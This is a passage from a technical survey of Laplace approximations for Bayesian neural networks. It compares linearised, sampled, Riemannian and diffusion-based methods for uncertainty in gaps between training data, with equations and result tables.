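| CIFAR-10, all convolutional | House numbers | 0.792 | 0.689 | 0.843 |

Linearised Laplace usually did best of the three, but a method could detect unfamiliar images well without being well calibrated. On FashionMNIST with the mixed network, sampled Laplace had an AUROC of 0.945 despite an ECE of 0.411. Its confidence was far too low on familiar images but even lower on unfamiliar ones, and AUROC depends only on how the images rank by confidence.

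Roy and colleagues found a larger difference between the two predictions. For the MNIST and FashionMNIST networks, sampled Laplace was close to chance at detecting unfamiliar data, and linearised Laplace beat it in all eight pairings of training and unfamiliar data. But the plain MAP network beat linearised Laplace in all eight pairings. A network with no weight uncertainty can therefore do well on this test, so a high AUROC is weak evidence that a method represents weight uncertainty correctly.

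It is even weaker evidence about gaps, because detecting photographs of house numbers is closer to extrapolation than to testing a held-out region between clusters of CIFAR-10 images. In regression, mean-field variational inference gave wide error bars when extrapolating but not between clusters.

Class probabilities can also be an unreliable guide to in-between uncertainty. If two neighbouring clusters belong to different classes, the decision boundary must pass between them, so even the MAP network, which ignores weight uncertainty, has high entropy somewhere in the gap. If both clusters belong to the same class, the logit may stay large all the way across. If it equals 8 at the midpoint, for example, a logit variance of 10 there lowers the predicted probability only from 99.97% to about 98.6%, so the entropy remains low although the weights are very uncertain. A test of in-between uncertainty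 would need to measure the logit variance itself, or hold out a region between clusters and count the errors there.

The closest that Immer et al. came to this was a plot for their two-dimensional classification problem. For a two-class prediction with probability $p$, the variance of the label splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}[y] = \mathbb{E}_\theta\bigl[p(1-p)\bigr] + \operatorname{Var}_\theta[p].$$

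The average of $p(1-p)$ measures ambiguity between the classes, and $\operatorname{Var}_\theta[p]$ measures disagreement between weight settings. With linearised Laplace and a full covariance, ambiguity was highest along the class boundary and disagreement away from the data. With a diagonal covariance, neither quantity showed a meaningful pattern. Sampled Laplace gave a large variance everywhere, including at the training points.

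## How the prior, the noise level and the covariance structure set the width of the error bars

Linearised error bars can widen in the right places and still be far too wide or too narrow. For regression, rewriting the posterior covariance separates the shape of the error bars from their size:

$$\Sigma = \sigma^2\Bigl(\sum_{n} J(x_n)^\top J(x_n) + \sigma^2\tau I\Bigr)^{-1}.$$

The matrix in brackets determines the relative widths of the error bars at different inputs. Once the product $\sigma^2\tau$ is fixed, the factor $\sigma^2$ in front scales them all together. The training targets affect the result only through the trained weights and the user's procedure for choosing $\sigma$ and $\tau$.

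### Noise near the data, the prior in the gap

In a direction where the GGN has eigenvalue $\lambda$, the posterior variance of the weights is $1/(\lambda+\tau)$, and $\lambda$ is proportional to $1/\sigma^2$. If $\lambda$ is much larger than $\tau$, the variance is proportional to $\sigma^2$ and the prior has little effect. If $\lambda$ is much smaller than $\tau$, the variance is about $1/\tau$ and the noise level has little effect. Error bars at the training inputs come mostly from directions with large eigenvalues, while error bars in a gap often come from directions with small ones.

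The table gives the standard deviation of the output, excluding observation noise, for the three-weight tanh network used earlier, with data at $-2$ and $2$. The trained weights stay fixed, as they do when users tune the prior after training.

| $\sigma$ | $\tau$ | $x=0$ | $x=1$ | $x=2$ (data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.032 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.031 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.027 |
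| 0.05 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.016 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.059 |

Raising $\tau$ a hundredfold narrows the error bars by about 13% at the data and by a factor of seven at $x=1$. Raising $\sigma$ fourfold makes them nearly four times wider at the data but only 1.2 times wider at $x=1$. The error bars at the midpoint change with both parameters, because the data constrain the bias a little. These choices also affect where the error bars are widest. With $\tau=0.1$ the network is much less certain at $x=1$ than at the midpoint, and with $\tau=10$ the reverse is true.

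### Why ordinary validation data say little about a gap

Many users choose the $\tau$ that gives the highest log-likelihood on validation data, which they usually take at random from the training set. Daxberger and colleagues set aside 15% of the training data for this, including on the gap splits, where none of those points lies in the gap.

Suppose $\tau=0.1$ is right for the tanh network and the alternative is $\tau=10$. With noise included, the two settings predict variances of 0.0110 and 0.0107 at $x=2$, so the correct setting scores better by an average of only 0.0001 nats per validation point. At $x=1$ the average advantage is about 15 nats per point. Real validation points in many dimensions lie some distance from the nearest training point, so they distinguish the settings better than points at $x=2$ do, but they mainly test the error bars over short distances.

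Validation can also mislead if the intervals leave out the noise. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* keeps only the $d$ directions with the largest GGN eigenvalues, and raises $d$ until the intervals cover enough held-out points. It tests this with a 2,701-weight network on samples of a sum of two sine waves with noise $\sigma=0.1$. Even with 50 directions, the 95% linearised intervals covered only about 75% of the held-out points for $N=100$ and 40% for $N=1000$. The paper attributes this to the posterior shrinking as data accumulate.

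A simpler explanation is that the intervals appear to include only uncertainty about the weights, while the held-out points are noisy, so even a perfect posterior would fail this test. With $d$ directions, the average variance due to the weights at the training points is at most $d\sigma^2/N$. Two standard deviations are then at most about $1.4\sigma$ for $N=100$ and $0.45\sigma$ for $N=1000$. Intervals of plus or minus those amounts would contain 84% and 35% of Gaussian noise, close to the reported figures.

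The paper's remedy is to divide the data term by $N$. With this change, four or fewer directions give the desired coverage in its regression tests. The weight uncertainty then substitutes for the noise. The error bars do not narrow as data accumulate, and they still omit the flat directions that matter in a gap between data points.

### Choosing both numbers by marginal likelihood

The alternative to validation is to maximise the marginal likelihood, MacKay's evidence, which is the probability density of the training targets after averaging over the prior. With residuals $r_n$ and GGN eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, the Laplace estimate is

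$$\log p(\mathcal D\mid\sigma,\tau)\approx -\frac N2\log(2\pi\sigma^2)-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_n r_n^2-\frac\tau2\lVert\hat\theta\rVert^2-\frac12\sum_i\log\Bigl(1+\frac{\lambda_i}{\tau}\Bigr).$$

The first two terms measure the fit. A large $\tau$ makes the third term costly, because the trained weights are then improbably big under the prior. A small $\tau$ makes the fourth costly, because the prior spreads its mass over many functions that do not fit the data. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

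$$\tau = \frac{\gamma}{\lVert\hat\theta\rVert^2},\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{\sum_n r_n^2}{N-\gamma},\qquad \gamma=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\tau}.$$

The quantity $\gamma$ is the number of directions in weight space that the data determine. Since $\gamma$ depends on $\tau$ and $\sigma$, one iterates until the values settle. A network fits some of the noise in its training data, so the plain average of the squared residuals underestimates $\sigma^2$. The formula for the noise corrects this common bias, which is 40% for a network with 100 training points and $\gamma=40$.

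The marginal likelihood depends on the linearised model's prior only through the kernel at pairs of training inputs, so it doesn't measure the uncertainty in a gap between them. A direction that leaves all training predictions unchanged has $\lambda_i=0$ and adds nothing to the last term, and at an exact minimum $\hat\theta$ has no component along it. Maximising the marginal likelihood therefore estimates $\tau$ from the directions the data inform and applies that estimate to the remaining directions, which is reasonable only if the weights share one prior variance.

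### Networks that never reach a minimum

MacKay's procedure alternates between retraining the network and updating the prior. Retraining takes too much computation for modern networks, so users now keep the weights fixed and update only the prior. *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (Antorán, Janz and colleagues, 2022) showed that this shortcut fails when training stops short of a minimum or when the network has normalisation layers, both of which are common in deep learning.

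The formula for the marginal likelihood assumes that $\hat\theta$ minimises the regularised loss. On a one-dimensional toy problem, the trained weights of a 2,600-weight network did not meet this condition, and the formula gave a prior so weak that the error bars were wider than the spread of the targets. A likely cause is the norm $\lVert\hat\theta\rVert^2$ in the formula for $\tau$. Weights left over from random initialisation can enlarge it without improving the fit, which makes $\tau$ too small.

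The remedy is to keep the Jacobians of the trained network, find the weights $\theta_\star$ that minimise the linearised model's own loss, and use $\lVert\theta_\star\rVert^2$ instead. The procedure alternates between finding $\theta_\star$ and updating $\tau$, while the original network still supplies the mean prediction. Longer training did not remove the need for this correction; the predictions based on the two versions of the formula moved further apart as training continued.

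Normalisation layers, such as batch norm, rescale a network's activations, so multiplying the weights that feed such a layer by any $k>0$ leaves the function unchanged. With weight decay, shrinking $k$ always lowers the loss, so the regularised loss has no minimum and no MAP estimate exists. The value of $k$ at the end of training depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the strength of the weight decay. Since the Jacobian entries for these weights scale as $1/k$, the error bars under a single shared $\tau$ also depend on those settings. Antorán and colleagues give each normalised group of weights, usually a layer, its own prior precision. The best precision for a group scales as $1/k^2$, which removes the dependence of the error bars on $k$.

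The table gives test negative log-likelihoods, where lower is better. The mean predictions within each row are identical, so the differences come from the error bars alone. FixUp is a way of training residual networks without normalisation layers.

| Network and task | Trained weights, one $\tau$ | $\theta_\star$, one $\tau$ | $\theta_\star$, one $\tau$ per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small ResNet, MNIST | 0.252 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
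| U-Net, image reconstruction | −1.164 | −1.793 | −2.240 |
| ResNet-50 with batch norm, CIFAR-10 | 0.570 | 0.190 | 0.194 |
| ResNet-50 with FixUp, CIFAR-10 | 0.412 | 0.249 | 0.193 |

Replacing the trained weights by $\theta_\star$ brings most of the improvement in the classification tasks. Separate precisions matter more for the U-Net, but they made a small FixUp network worse. The best ResNet-50 scores, 0.109 with batch norm and 0.096 with FixUp, came from a simplified linear model whose derivation requires a fully normalised network. A FixUp network is not fully normalised, so a good test score does not prove that the theory behind a prior applies. These scores also do not measure in-between uncertainty, because none of the test sets comes from a gap in the training data.

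### Carrying the prior from a small network to a large one

The effect of the prior precision $\tau$ depends on the size of the network. Under the prior, the linearised output has variance $\lVert J(x)\rVert^2/\tau$, where the squared norm is a sum over all weights. A wider network has more terms in this sum, so its error bars in a gap between data points can be wider for the same $\tau$. Searching for a new $\tau$ requires evaluating the large network's posterior repeatedly.

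In *σTransfer*, Bergna, Ruiz Mazo and colleagues (2026) search for $\tau$ on a small network and reuse the value on wider ones. They train with the maximal update parametrisation (μP), which scales each layer's initial weights, multipliers and learning rate with its width. They also multiply the prior precision of each weight matrix by a predetermined factor based on its width and the μP rules. They prove that, for ReLU networks of fixed depth and under some regularity conditions, the prior kernel approaches a limit as the width grows. One value of $\tau$ then gives nearly the same error bars in all sufficiently wide networks.

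In an MNIST test, the small network had 128 units per layer and the large one 4,096, with a full covariance over the last layer. The test measured how much the large network's negative log-likelihood rose when it used the small network's precision instead of its own.

| Training and prior | Typical ratio between the two best precisions | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, one shared $\tau$ | 3.4 | 0.098 |
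| μP training, one shared $\tau$ | 27 | 0.157 |
| μP training, scaled prior | 1.2 | 0.002 |

The search took 1.5 seconds on the small network and 7,560 seconds on the large one. μP training alone does not solve the problem (middle row). On FreeSolv, a molecular regression dataset, the penalty fell from 0.45 nats with standard training to 0.0005. Bergna and colleagues also tested public language models with one and seven billion parameters, again with a Gaussian over the last layer only. The selected precision was the same for both sizes on seven of ten tasks.

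The method transfers the value selected on the small network, whether or not it is a good one. On MNIST, the large network's marginal likelihood peaked at a different precision from the one with the best test score, so a transferred value could by accident score better than the one selected on the large network itself. With a full covariance over all weights, tested on two datasets with networks of 32 and 128 units per layer, transfer improved the score by 0.007 nats on one dataset and worsened it by 0.078 on the other. The experiments did not include gap splits, but the molecular datasets come closest because their training and test molecules have different core structures.

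### What each covariance keeps

A full covariance keeps the correlations between all pairs of weights, and losing them distorts the error bars most in the gap between clusters. The table shows results for several covariances that require less computation, using the tanh network $v\tanh(wx+b)$ with $\sigma=0.1$ and $\tau=1$.

| Covariance | $x=0$ | $x=1$ | $x=2$ (data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
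| Separate block for each layer | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Last layer only ($v$) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Subnetwork of $w$ and $b$ | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Subnetwork of $v$ and $w$ | 0 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Two largest GGN eigenvectors | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 |

The Kronecker-factored covariance, or KFAC, has a separate block for each layer. Within a layer, the GGN averages products of two matrices, one built from the layer's inputs and one from the derivatives at its outputs. KFAC instead averages each matrix separately and multiplies the averages, so a layer of 50 by 50 weights requires storing 5,000 numbers instead of 6.25 million. KFAC keeps some correlations within a layer but none between layers, so in a gap it misses changes in which one layer compensates for another, such as the trade-off between $v$ and $w$.

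A diagonal covariance also ignores the correlations within a layer. In this small network it gives the same numbers as the layer blocks, because $w$ and $b$ happen to be uncorrelated.

A last-layer covariance keeps every correlation between the output weights but leaves out all uncertainty about the features, as with the fixed ReLU kinks described earlier. It can still produce in-between uncertainty if the network has suitable features, but with a single tanh unit it produces none at the midpoint.

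A subnetwork covariance keeps all correlations within a chosen set of weights and fixes the rest at their trained values. Raha and colleagues prove that this underestimates the full predictive variance on average over inputs like the training data, and that adding weights to the set brings the estimate closer to the full variance. For the linearised Gaussian, the bound holds at every input, including inputs in a gap in the training data, because fixing the remaining weights amounts to conditioning on them, and conditioning a Gaussian never increases the variance of a linear function of it. The same argument applies to last-layer methods.

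That bound assumes an unchanged prior. Daxberger and colleagues lower the prior precision from $\tau$ to $\tau S/P$ when they keep $S$ of $P$ weights, so that the subnetwork produces about as much prior variance in the output as the full network. With this adjustment, the subnetwork's error bars can be wider than the full network's.

### Choosing the subnetwork

Daxberger and colleagues choose the subnetwork whose posterior is closest to the full posterior in Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. For this step only, they treat the weights as independent, which means they keep the weights with the largest posterior variances.

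The one-dimensional test described earlier kept 50%, 3% or 1% of the weights and used a hand-picked $\tau$ of 3. Even randomly chosen subnetworks retained some uncertainty between the clusters, and those chosen by the variance rule retained more with fewer weights. This test slightly favours the rule, because the network was small enough to compute the exact variance of each weight.

In tests on the wine, kin8nm and protein datasets, larger networks still outperformed smaller ones when the number of weights treated as random was limited to the smaller network's total. So for a covariance matrix of a given size, it was usually better to cover some of the weights in a large network than all the weights in a small one.

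The variance rule can go wrong because a weight's variance may depend on other weights being free to compensate for changes in it. In the tanh network, $w$ and $b$ have the largest variances. Keeping only those two holds $v$ fixed, but $w$ was uncertain because $v$ could compensate for it. A larger network has more weights that can compensate in place of $v$.

Diagonal Laplace caused a more serious problem when Daxberger and colleagues used it to estimate the variances for an image classifier with 11 million weights. It gave the largest variances to weights behind ReLU units that were off for every training image. Those weights kept their prior variance but barely affected the output, so they switched to variances from SWAG, which records how weights move during training.

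Raha and colleagues instead rank weights by their squared derivatives, averaged over a reference set of inputs. A second version of their method also accounts for correlations. One of their baselines is the variance rule with the diagonal estimate that Daxberger and colleagues stopped using for images, so its poor results are weaker evidence about the version with SWAG.

For a network of 98,801 weights trained on YearPredictionMSD, a dataset for predicting the release year of songs, the diagonal variance rule gave 95% intervals whose coverage was too low at every subnetwork size from 50 to 10,000 weights. Both new methods approached the coverage of an ensemble of separately trained networks once the subnetwork was large enough. They also gave more reliable coverage than the baselines on a two-class version of CIFAR-10.

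These coverage figures measure how often the intervals contained the predictions of a reference network with more training, not the observed targets. Coverage therefore still looks good if both networks are wrong in the same way. The figures also come only from test points in the same region as the training data, with the prior precision fixed at 1.

The choice of reference inputs strongly affects the error bars in gaps. If the reference set is the training data, the tanh network's largest squared derivatives belong to $v$ and then $w$. A subnetwork of these two weights gives nearly the full standard deviation at $x=1$, but gives zero at the midpoint, where only $b$ contributes. The method accepts unlabelled test inputs as its reference set, so a user who knows where the gap is could include inputs from it.

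### Avoiding the matrix altogether

At 11 million weights, a full covariance matrix would take about 500 terabytes. One way around this is to draw samples from the linearised model's posterior without ever forming its covariance. Antorán, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling-based inference for large linear models with application to linearised Laplace*, do it by solving a random regression problem. Draw artificial noise $\varepsilon_n$ with variance $\sigma^2$ for every training point and a vector $z_0$ from the prior, then minimise

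$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_n\bigl(J(x_n)z-\varepsilon_n\bigr)^2+\frac\tau2\lVert z-z_0\rVert^2 .$$

The solution is $z=\Sigma\bigl(\tau z_0+\sum_n J(x_n)^\top\varepsilon_n/\sigma^2\bigr)$. The vector in brackets has covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$, so $z$ has covariance $\Sigma\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma=\Sigma$, as required. Gradient descent needs only products of Jacobians with vectors, which software computes without storing the Jacobians.

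Each sample $z$ gives a linearised prediction $f_{\hat\theta}(x)+J(x)z$, whereas sampled Laplace runs the random weights through the original network. With 64 samples, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 9%. The average of $z^\top Gz$ over the samples, where $G$ is the GGN, estimates $\gamma$, so the same samples can be used to update $\tau$. For networks with normalisation layers, Antorán, Padhy and colleagues rescale the Jacobian features, which removes the dependence on $k$ without adding a precision for each layer. They applied the method to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million images and 1,000 classes.

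If the optimisation stops early, starting from $z_0$ leaves too much variance in the directions that have not converged, which makes the error bars conservative, while starting from zero leaves too little. The flat directions that widen the error bars in a gap converge slowest, so starting from zero makes the error bars there too narrow.

The Gaussian process form also avoids the $P\times P$ matrix, but its own matrix grows with the number of training points and outputs and can become too big. *Accelerated Linearized Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Deng, Zhou and Zhu, 2022) uses the Nyström method to shrink it. The method computes the neural tangent kernel for a sample of training points and takes its $K$ leading eigenvectors. Each eigenvector defines a direction in weight space, and the derivatives of the output along these directions become $K$ features for a linear model.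 Only a $K\times K$ matrix then needs inverting, and $K$ can be below 100.

On noisy samples of a sine wave, Deng and colleagues judged the resulting error bars to be as good as or better than those from KFAC, diagonal and last-layer covariances. They also prove that the result approaches the full linearised one as the kernel approximation improves. In a gap, however, the kernel approximation may be poor. The $K$ directions are combinations of Jacobians at training points, so they exclude every weight change that does not affect the training predictions. For the tanh network, this reduces the standard deviation at $x=1$ from 0.33 to 0.13 (last row of the table above). Using a random subset of the data in the exact kernel formula, as Immer and colleagues do, makes the error bars too wide instead.

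### Decisions that depend on the variance between observations

Bayesian optimisation searches for the minimum of a function that is slow or expensive to evaluate. A surrogate model, usually a Gaussian process, predicts the function from the points tried so far, and a rule called the acquisition function picks the next point from the predicted mean and uncertainty. One such rule picks the input where the mean minus two standard deviations is lowest.

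The size of the error bars affects this choice. Suppose the tanh network is the surrogate and predicts a mean of 0.05 at one of the observed points and 0.35 at $x=1$. With $\tau=10$, the scores at these points are about 0 and 0.08, so the rule selects the point near the data. With $\tau=0.1$, the score at $x=1$ is about −1.6, so the rule selects that point, which is in the gap.

*Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* tested linearised Laplace as the surrogate on three problems, each starting from 20 random points. Two were the standard two-input test functions Branin and Ackley. The third was to find a particular MNIST image among all 784-pixel images, given only the distance to it. Linearised Laplace matched or beat a tuned Gaussian process with a standard kernel on all three. On the image problem, the Gaussian process did no better than random search,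 while linearised Laplace came close to the target within a few iterations. A convolutional network gave steadier results than a fully connected one.

According to the study, these results were due to the accuracy of the networks' mean predictions, so they are weak evidence that the error bars had the right width. Choosing the prior by marginal likelihood once after training worked about as well as updating it throughout training, and took less time. The networks took longer than the Gaussian process to propose each new point, but the Gaussian process ran out of memory after about 800 iterations.

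The method can fail if the search region has no limits. Far from the data, a ReLU network's output is linear in the input, and its linearised standard deviation also grows linearly. The acquisition function can then keep improving with distance, so the search proposes points ever further away. The study recommends bounding the inputs and spreading the initial points at random within the bounds, which helped to some degree. More of the search then involves predicting between observations, where the linearised Laplace variance is more useful. Other activation functions might also help.

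Raha and colleagues tested how the choice of covariance affects decisions in a game with five actions. One action gives a high reward, but only in a thin ring that covers about a tenth of the input space. They used a network with 11,001 weights and measured regret, the total reward lost by not choosing the best action, over 16,000 rounds.

| Random weights | Mean regret ± standard error |
|---|---|
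| None (MAP) | 43,299 ± 7,147 |
| Last layer | 30,266 ± 6,573 |
| 500, diagonal variance rule | 33,796 ± 7,465 |
| 500, largest squared derivatives | 8,212 ± 355 |

The last two rows use the same number of random weights and the same prior precision, so the fourfold difference comes from which weights are random. The ring lies at the edge of the input space, so this is closer to a test of extrapolation than of in-between uncertainty.

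## Sampling methods that keep the original network

A network can avoid underfitting without being linearised if its weights are sampled from a suitable distribution. HMC, for example, runs the original network with every weight sample and fits the data because its samples come from the exact posterior. HMC is too slow for most networks, so several methods start from the Laplace posterior and change how the weights are sampled. To replace linearising, these methods must restore the fit at the data without removing the uncertainty in gaps between the data.

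### Damping and a larger prior precision

The simplest change is to narrow the Gaussian by raising the prior precision after training. This hardly affects directions that the data determine well, but in the kernel the variance is inversely proportional to the prior precision.

Damping, as Ritter, Botev and Barber used it in 2018, narrows some directions further. In a Kronecker-factored layer, each curvature eigenvalue is a product $ab$ of one eigenvalue from each factor. The exact precision would be $ab+\tau$, but the matrix with those eigenvalues is no longer a Kronecker product, so it is harder to invert. Ritter and colleagues instead added $\sqrt\tau$ to both factors:

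$$(a+\sqrt\tau)(b+\sqrt\tau) = ab+\tau+\sqrt\tau\,(a+b).$$

If $a=0$, $b=100$ and $\tau=1$, the curvature from the data is zero in that direction, but the precision is 101 instead of 1. Ritter and colleagues also used validation data to tune $\tau$ and the factor multiplying the curvature.

The table shows the effect of narrowing in the gap between data at $x=-2$ and $x=2$ for the three-weight network $v\tanh(wx+b)$. It gives the mean output at $x=2$, where the trained network outputs 0.96, and the standard deviation of the output at three inputs, excluding observation noise.

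| Prediction | Mean at $x=2$ | S.d. at $x=2$ (data) | S.d. at $x=1$ | S.d. at $x=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearised, $\tau=1$ | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Sampled, $\tau=1$ | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Sampled, $\tau=10$ | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Sampled, $\tau=100$ | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

With $\tau=1$, sampled Laplace is less certain at the data than in the gap. A precision of 100 restores the fit but reduces the standard deviation at $x=1$ to only 0.05, because the fit and the standard deviation depend on the same kernel direction.

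Tuning the prior precision can remove practically all the uncertainty that a Laplace approximation adds. In *Tubular Low-Rank Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks*, a revision of the paper first titled *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks*, David (2025) tuned two last-layer Laplace predictions, one sampled and one linearised, by validation log-likelihood on CIFAR-100, which has 100 image classes. The search selected a prior precision of 10,000 for both, which made their predictions practically the same as the MAP network's.

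### Following the loss surface

The Riemannian Laplace approximation keeps the width of the Gaussian but bends the route from the MAP estimate to each sample. Bergamin and colleagues introduced it in *Riemannian Laplace approximations for Bayesian neural networks*. They picture the regularised loss $L$ as a surface, with its height above each weight setting equal to the loss. Sampling takes three steps:

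1. Draw a vector $u$ from $\mathcal N(0,\Sigma)$, the Laplace posterior shifted to have mean zero.
2. Start at the MAP estimate with velocity $u$ and travel for one unit of time along a geodesic, the straightest possible path on the surface.
3. Run the original network with the weights at the end of the path.

On a flat surface the path is a straight line ending at $\hat\theta+u$, which is an ordinary Laplace sample. On the loss surface, the weights $c(t)$ obey

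$$\ddot c = -\,\frac{\nabla L(c)}{1+\lVert\nabla L(c)\rVert^2}\;\dot c^\top H(c)\,\dot c .$$

The last factor is the curvature of the loss in the direction of travel. If the loss curves upwards, the factor is positive and the path turns downhill.

The construction also limits how much a sample can raise the loss. The path has length $\lVert u\rVert$ along the surface and can't climb higher than its length, so the loss rises by at most $\lVert u\rVert$. In the network $w_1w_2x$, a draw of length 3.16 along $(1,-1)$ gave an output of $-4$ at the training point, where the target is 1. If the weights follow the surface instead, the output stays between about 0.75 and 1.25. For a network with 2,701 weights, 100 training points and $\tau=1$, a typical draw has length about 51, so the loss rises by at most about half a nat per training point.

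Bergamin and colleagues tested the method on a one-dimensional regression dataset of 200 points, leaving a gap in the training data by holding out points with inputs between 1.5 and 3. They used tanh networks with one hidden layer of 15 units or two layers of 10. They reported that the Riemannian samples gave reliable uncertainty in the gap with both networks, whereas sampled Laplace again had trouble, but they published only plots and no scores for the gap. They don't claim an advantage over linearised Laplace in this test.

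They also combined the two ideas by following the loss surface of the linearised model and predicting with that model. With the smaller network, the result resembled linearised Laplace. With the larger one, the samples moved to weights that had low loss under the linearised model but were far from the MAP estimate, and the error bars did not cover the true data in the gap. Using a random subset of the training data for each path reduced the problem. There is little reason to expect this combination to help in regression, because the linearised model's posterior is already exactly Gaussian.

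The published comparisons with linearised Laplace use classification tasks. The table shows negative log-likelihoods (lower is better) for networks with one hidden layer of 50 tanh units and a tuned prior. The last column repeats the linearised Laplace scores of Immer and colleagues, who used two such layers and different data splits.

| Dataset | MAP | Sampled | Linearised | Riemannian | Linearised (Immer and colleagues) |
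|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 0.975 | 1.209 | 0.875 | 0.454 | 0.428 |
| Glass | 2.084 | 1.737 | 1.365 | 1.047 | 0.86 |
| Ionosphere | 1.032 | 0.673 | 0.497 | 0.344 | 0.29 |
| Waveform | 1.076 | 0.888 | 0.640 | 0.459 | 0.339 |
| Australian credit | 1.306 | 0.684 | 0.570 | 0.541 | 0.32 |
| Breast cancer | 0.225 | 0.594 | 0.327 | 0.176 | 0.10 |

In the experiment by Bergamin and colleagues, the Riemannian method beat linearised Laplace on all six datasets. But Immer and colleagues reported linearised Laplace scores that are better than the Riemannian method's on all six. Bergamin and colleagues' MAP networks were also far worse than those of Immer and colleagues, so the Riemannian method may have gained partly by repairing badly trained networks. The evidence that it improves on sampled Laplace is much firmer. The Riemannian method also depends less on tuning, and it scored slightly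 better on four of the six datasets with an untuned prior.

The curved paths take a lot of computation because every solver step needs a gradient and a Hessian-vector product over the training data, and networks with more weights need more steps. Bergamin and colleagues therefore used a small convolutional network and 5,000 training images for their image experiments.

The samples also lie too close to the MAP estimate. Yu, Hartmann and colleagues (2023), in *Riemannian Laplace Approximation with the Fisher Metric*, prove that the endpoint is almost always nearer to it than the ordinary Laplace sample is, even when the true posterior is Gaussian and ordinary Laplace is exact. For a single weight whose Gaussian posterior has standard deviation 0.1, a draw of 0.1 should end 0.1 from the mean, but it ends only 0.042 away because part of the path's length goes into climbing the loss surface.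 With a standard deviation of 1, a draw of 1 ends 0.89 away. The bias is therefore strongest in directions that the data determine well, and it should affect error bars at the data more than those in a gap.

Yu and colleagues offer two corrections. One adjusts the starting velocity so that the samples are exact for a Gaussian posterior, though solving for that velocity can be slow and unstable. The other measures distance with the Fisher information plus the prior precision, which for regression is the GGN plus $\tau I$. In a linear model this matrix is the same everywhere, so the paths are straight and the method reduces to ordinary Laplace. Both versions become exact as the dataset grows, provided the data determine every weight.

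### Laplace diffusion

Roy and colleagues use the same matrix but replace the smooth path with a random walk. With $K$ steps and $G(\theta)=\text{GGN}(\theta)+\tau I$, the basic update is

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\frac{1}{\sqrt K}\,G(\theta_k)^{-1/2}\varepsilon_k ,\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,I),\qquad \theta_0=\hat\theta .$$

One method computes the GGN at the current weights, takes a small random step with the matching covariance, and repeats. The directions that preserve the training predictions change as the weights move, and recomputing the GGN at each step lets the walk follow them.

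A single step of Roy and colleagues' diffusion gives a draw from the Laplace posterior, and they describe linearised Laplace as this one-step version. The network's linear expansion is accurate for a very small step, but linearised Laplace uses it over the full length of the draw. With many steps, each relies on the expansion only locally, which is meant to make the original network usable.

The walk can also be restricted to some directions. In the kernel version, every step leaves the training predictions unchanged to first order. Roy and colleagues proved that the ideal, continuous form of this version has zero variance at the training points. The proof assumes that the stacked Jacobian of the training points has full rank. At a new input, the variance is positive if at least one weight setting that the diffusion can reach changes the prediction there. Since one such setting is enough,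 a prediction in a gap could meet this condition and still be badly overconfident.

A computer can't follow the continuous diffusion exactly, and smaller steps alone don't guarantee the result. In the network $w_1w_2x$, a step of length $\delta$ along the kernel multiplies the output at $x=1$ by exactly

$$1-\frac{\delta^2}{w_1^2+w_2^2}.$$

Taking many small steps from $(1,1)$ instead of one long step keeps the output positive. The output still typically falls well below 1, because the squared step lengths add up to about 10. The exact diffusion equation contains a correction term that steers the weights back to the curve $w_1w_2=1$. Roy and colleagues omit this term because it takes too much computation, and cite earlier work showing that the resulting error is bounded.

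The paper's benchmarks use a different version, called Laplace diffusion, to which the theorem does not apply. It moves only along directions that change the training predictions, where the GGN has positive eigenvalues. Excluding the kernel prevents underfitting, but it also loses the kernel's share of the uncertainty in a gap, as the Nyström method does. Later steps may recover some of this uncertainty as the directions change, but the construction does not guarantee it.

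Laplace diffusion scored better than linearised Laplace on the image classifiers discussed earlier, but those tests did not include a held-out gap between clusters. Sampling has the same complexity as in standard Laplace approximations but takes longer by a constant factor, because it recomputes the GGN at every step. Diagonal and block-diagonal approximations make the steps easier to compute, but they don't preserve the kernel.

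David divides the directions in a similar way. It samples in a small set of directions to which the training loss is sensitive (30 in the main experiment). To cover the flat directions, it also builds one path away from the MAP estimate, with gradient corrections meant to keep the loss low, and samples around points along it. On CIFAR-100, sampling around the MAP estimate alone gave almost all of the improvement in calibration. In a one-dimensional regression test, the path did not keep the training loss near its minimum, and tuned linearised Laplace gave better predictions. That test covered extrapolation, with training inputs between $-3$ and $3$ and test inputs between $-6$ and $6$.

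### Several functions that fit the same data

All these methods start from one trained network, as linearised Laplace does. Training again from different initial weights may produce a network that fits the data on both sides of the gap but makes different predictions inside it. If no low-loss path connects the two solutions, local sampling around the first will almost never reach the second.

Suppose two networks agree at the data but predict 0.2 and 1.0 in the middle of a gap, each with a linearised standard deviation of 0.1. Starting from the first network, the second prediction is eight standard deviations away. A mixture that keeps both has a larger variance, because for components with weights $c_k$, means $m_k$ and standard deviations $s_k$,

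$$\operatorname{Var}[f(x)] = \sum_k c_k s_k^2 + \sum_k c_k\,(m_k-\bar m)^2 ,\qquad \bar m=\sum_k c_km_k .$$

With equal weights, the standard deviation is 0.41. The predictive distribution also has two separate peaks.

Egéa, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-modal Laplace based sampling*, analyse such a mixture in weight space. They place a Laplace approximation at each local minimum $\theta_k$ of the loss and set

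$$c_k \;\propto\; e^{-L(\theta_k)}\,\det(H_k)^{-1/2},$$

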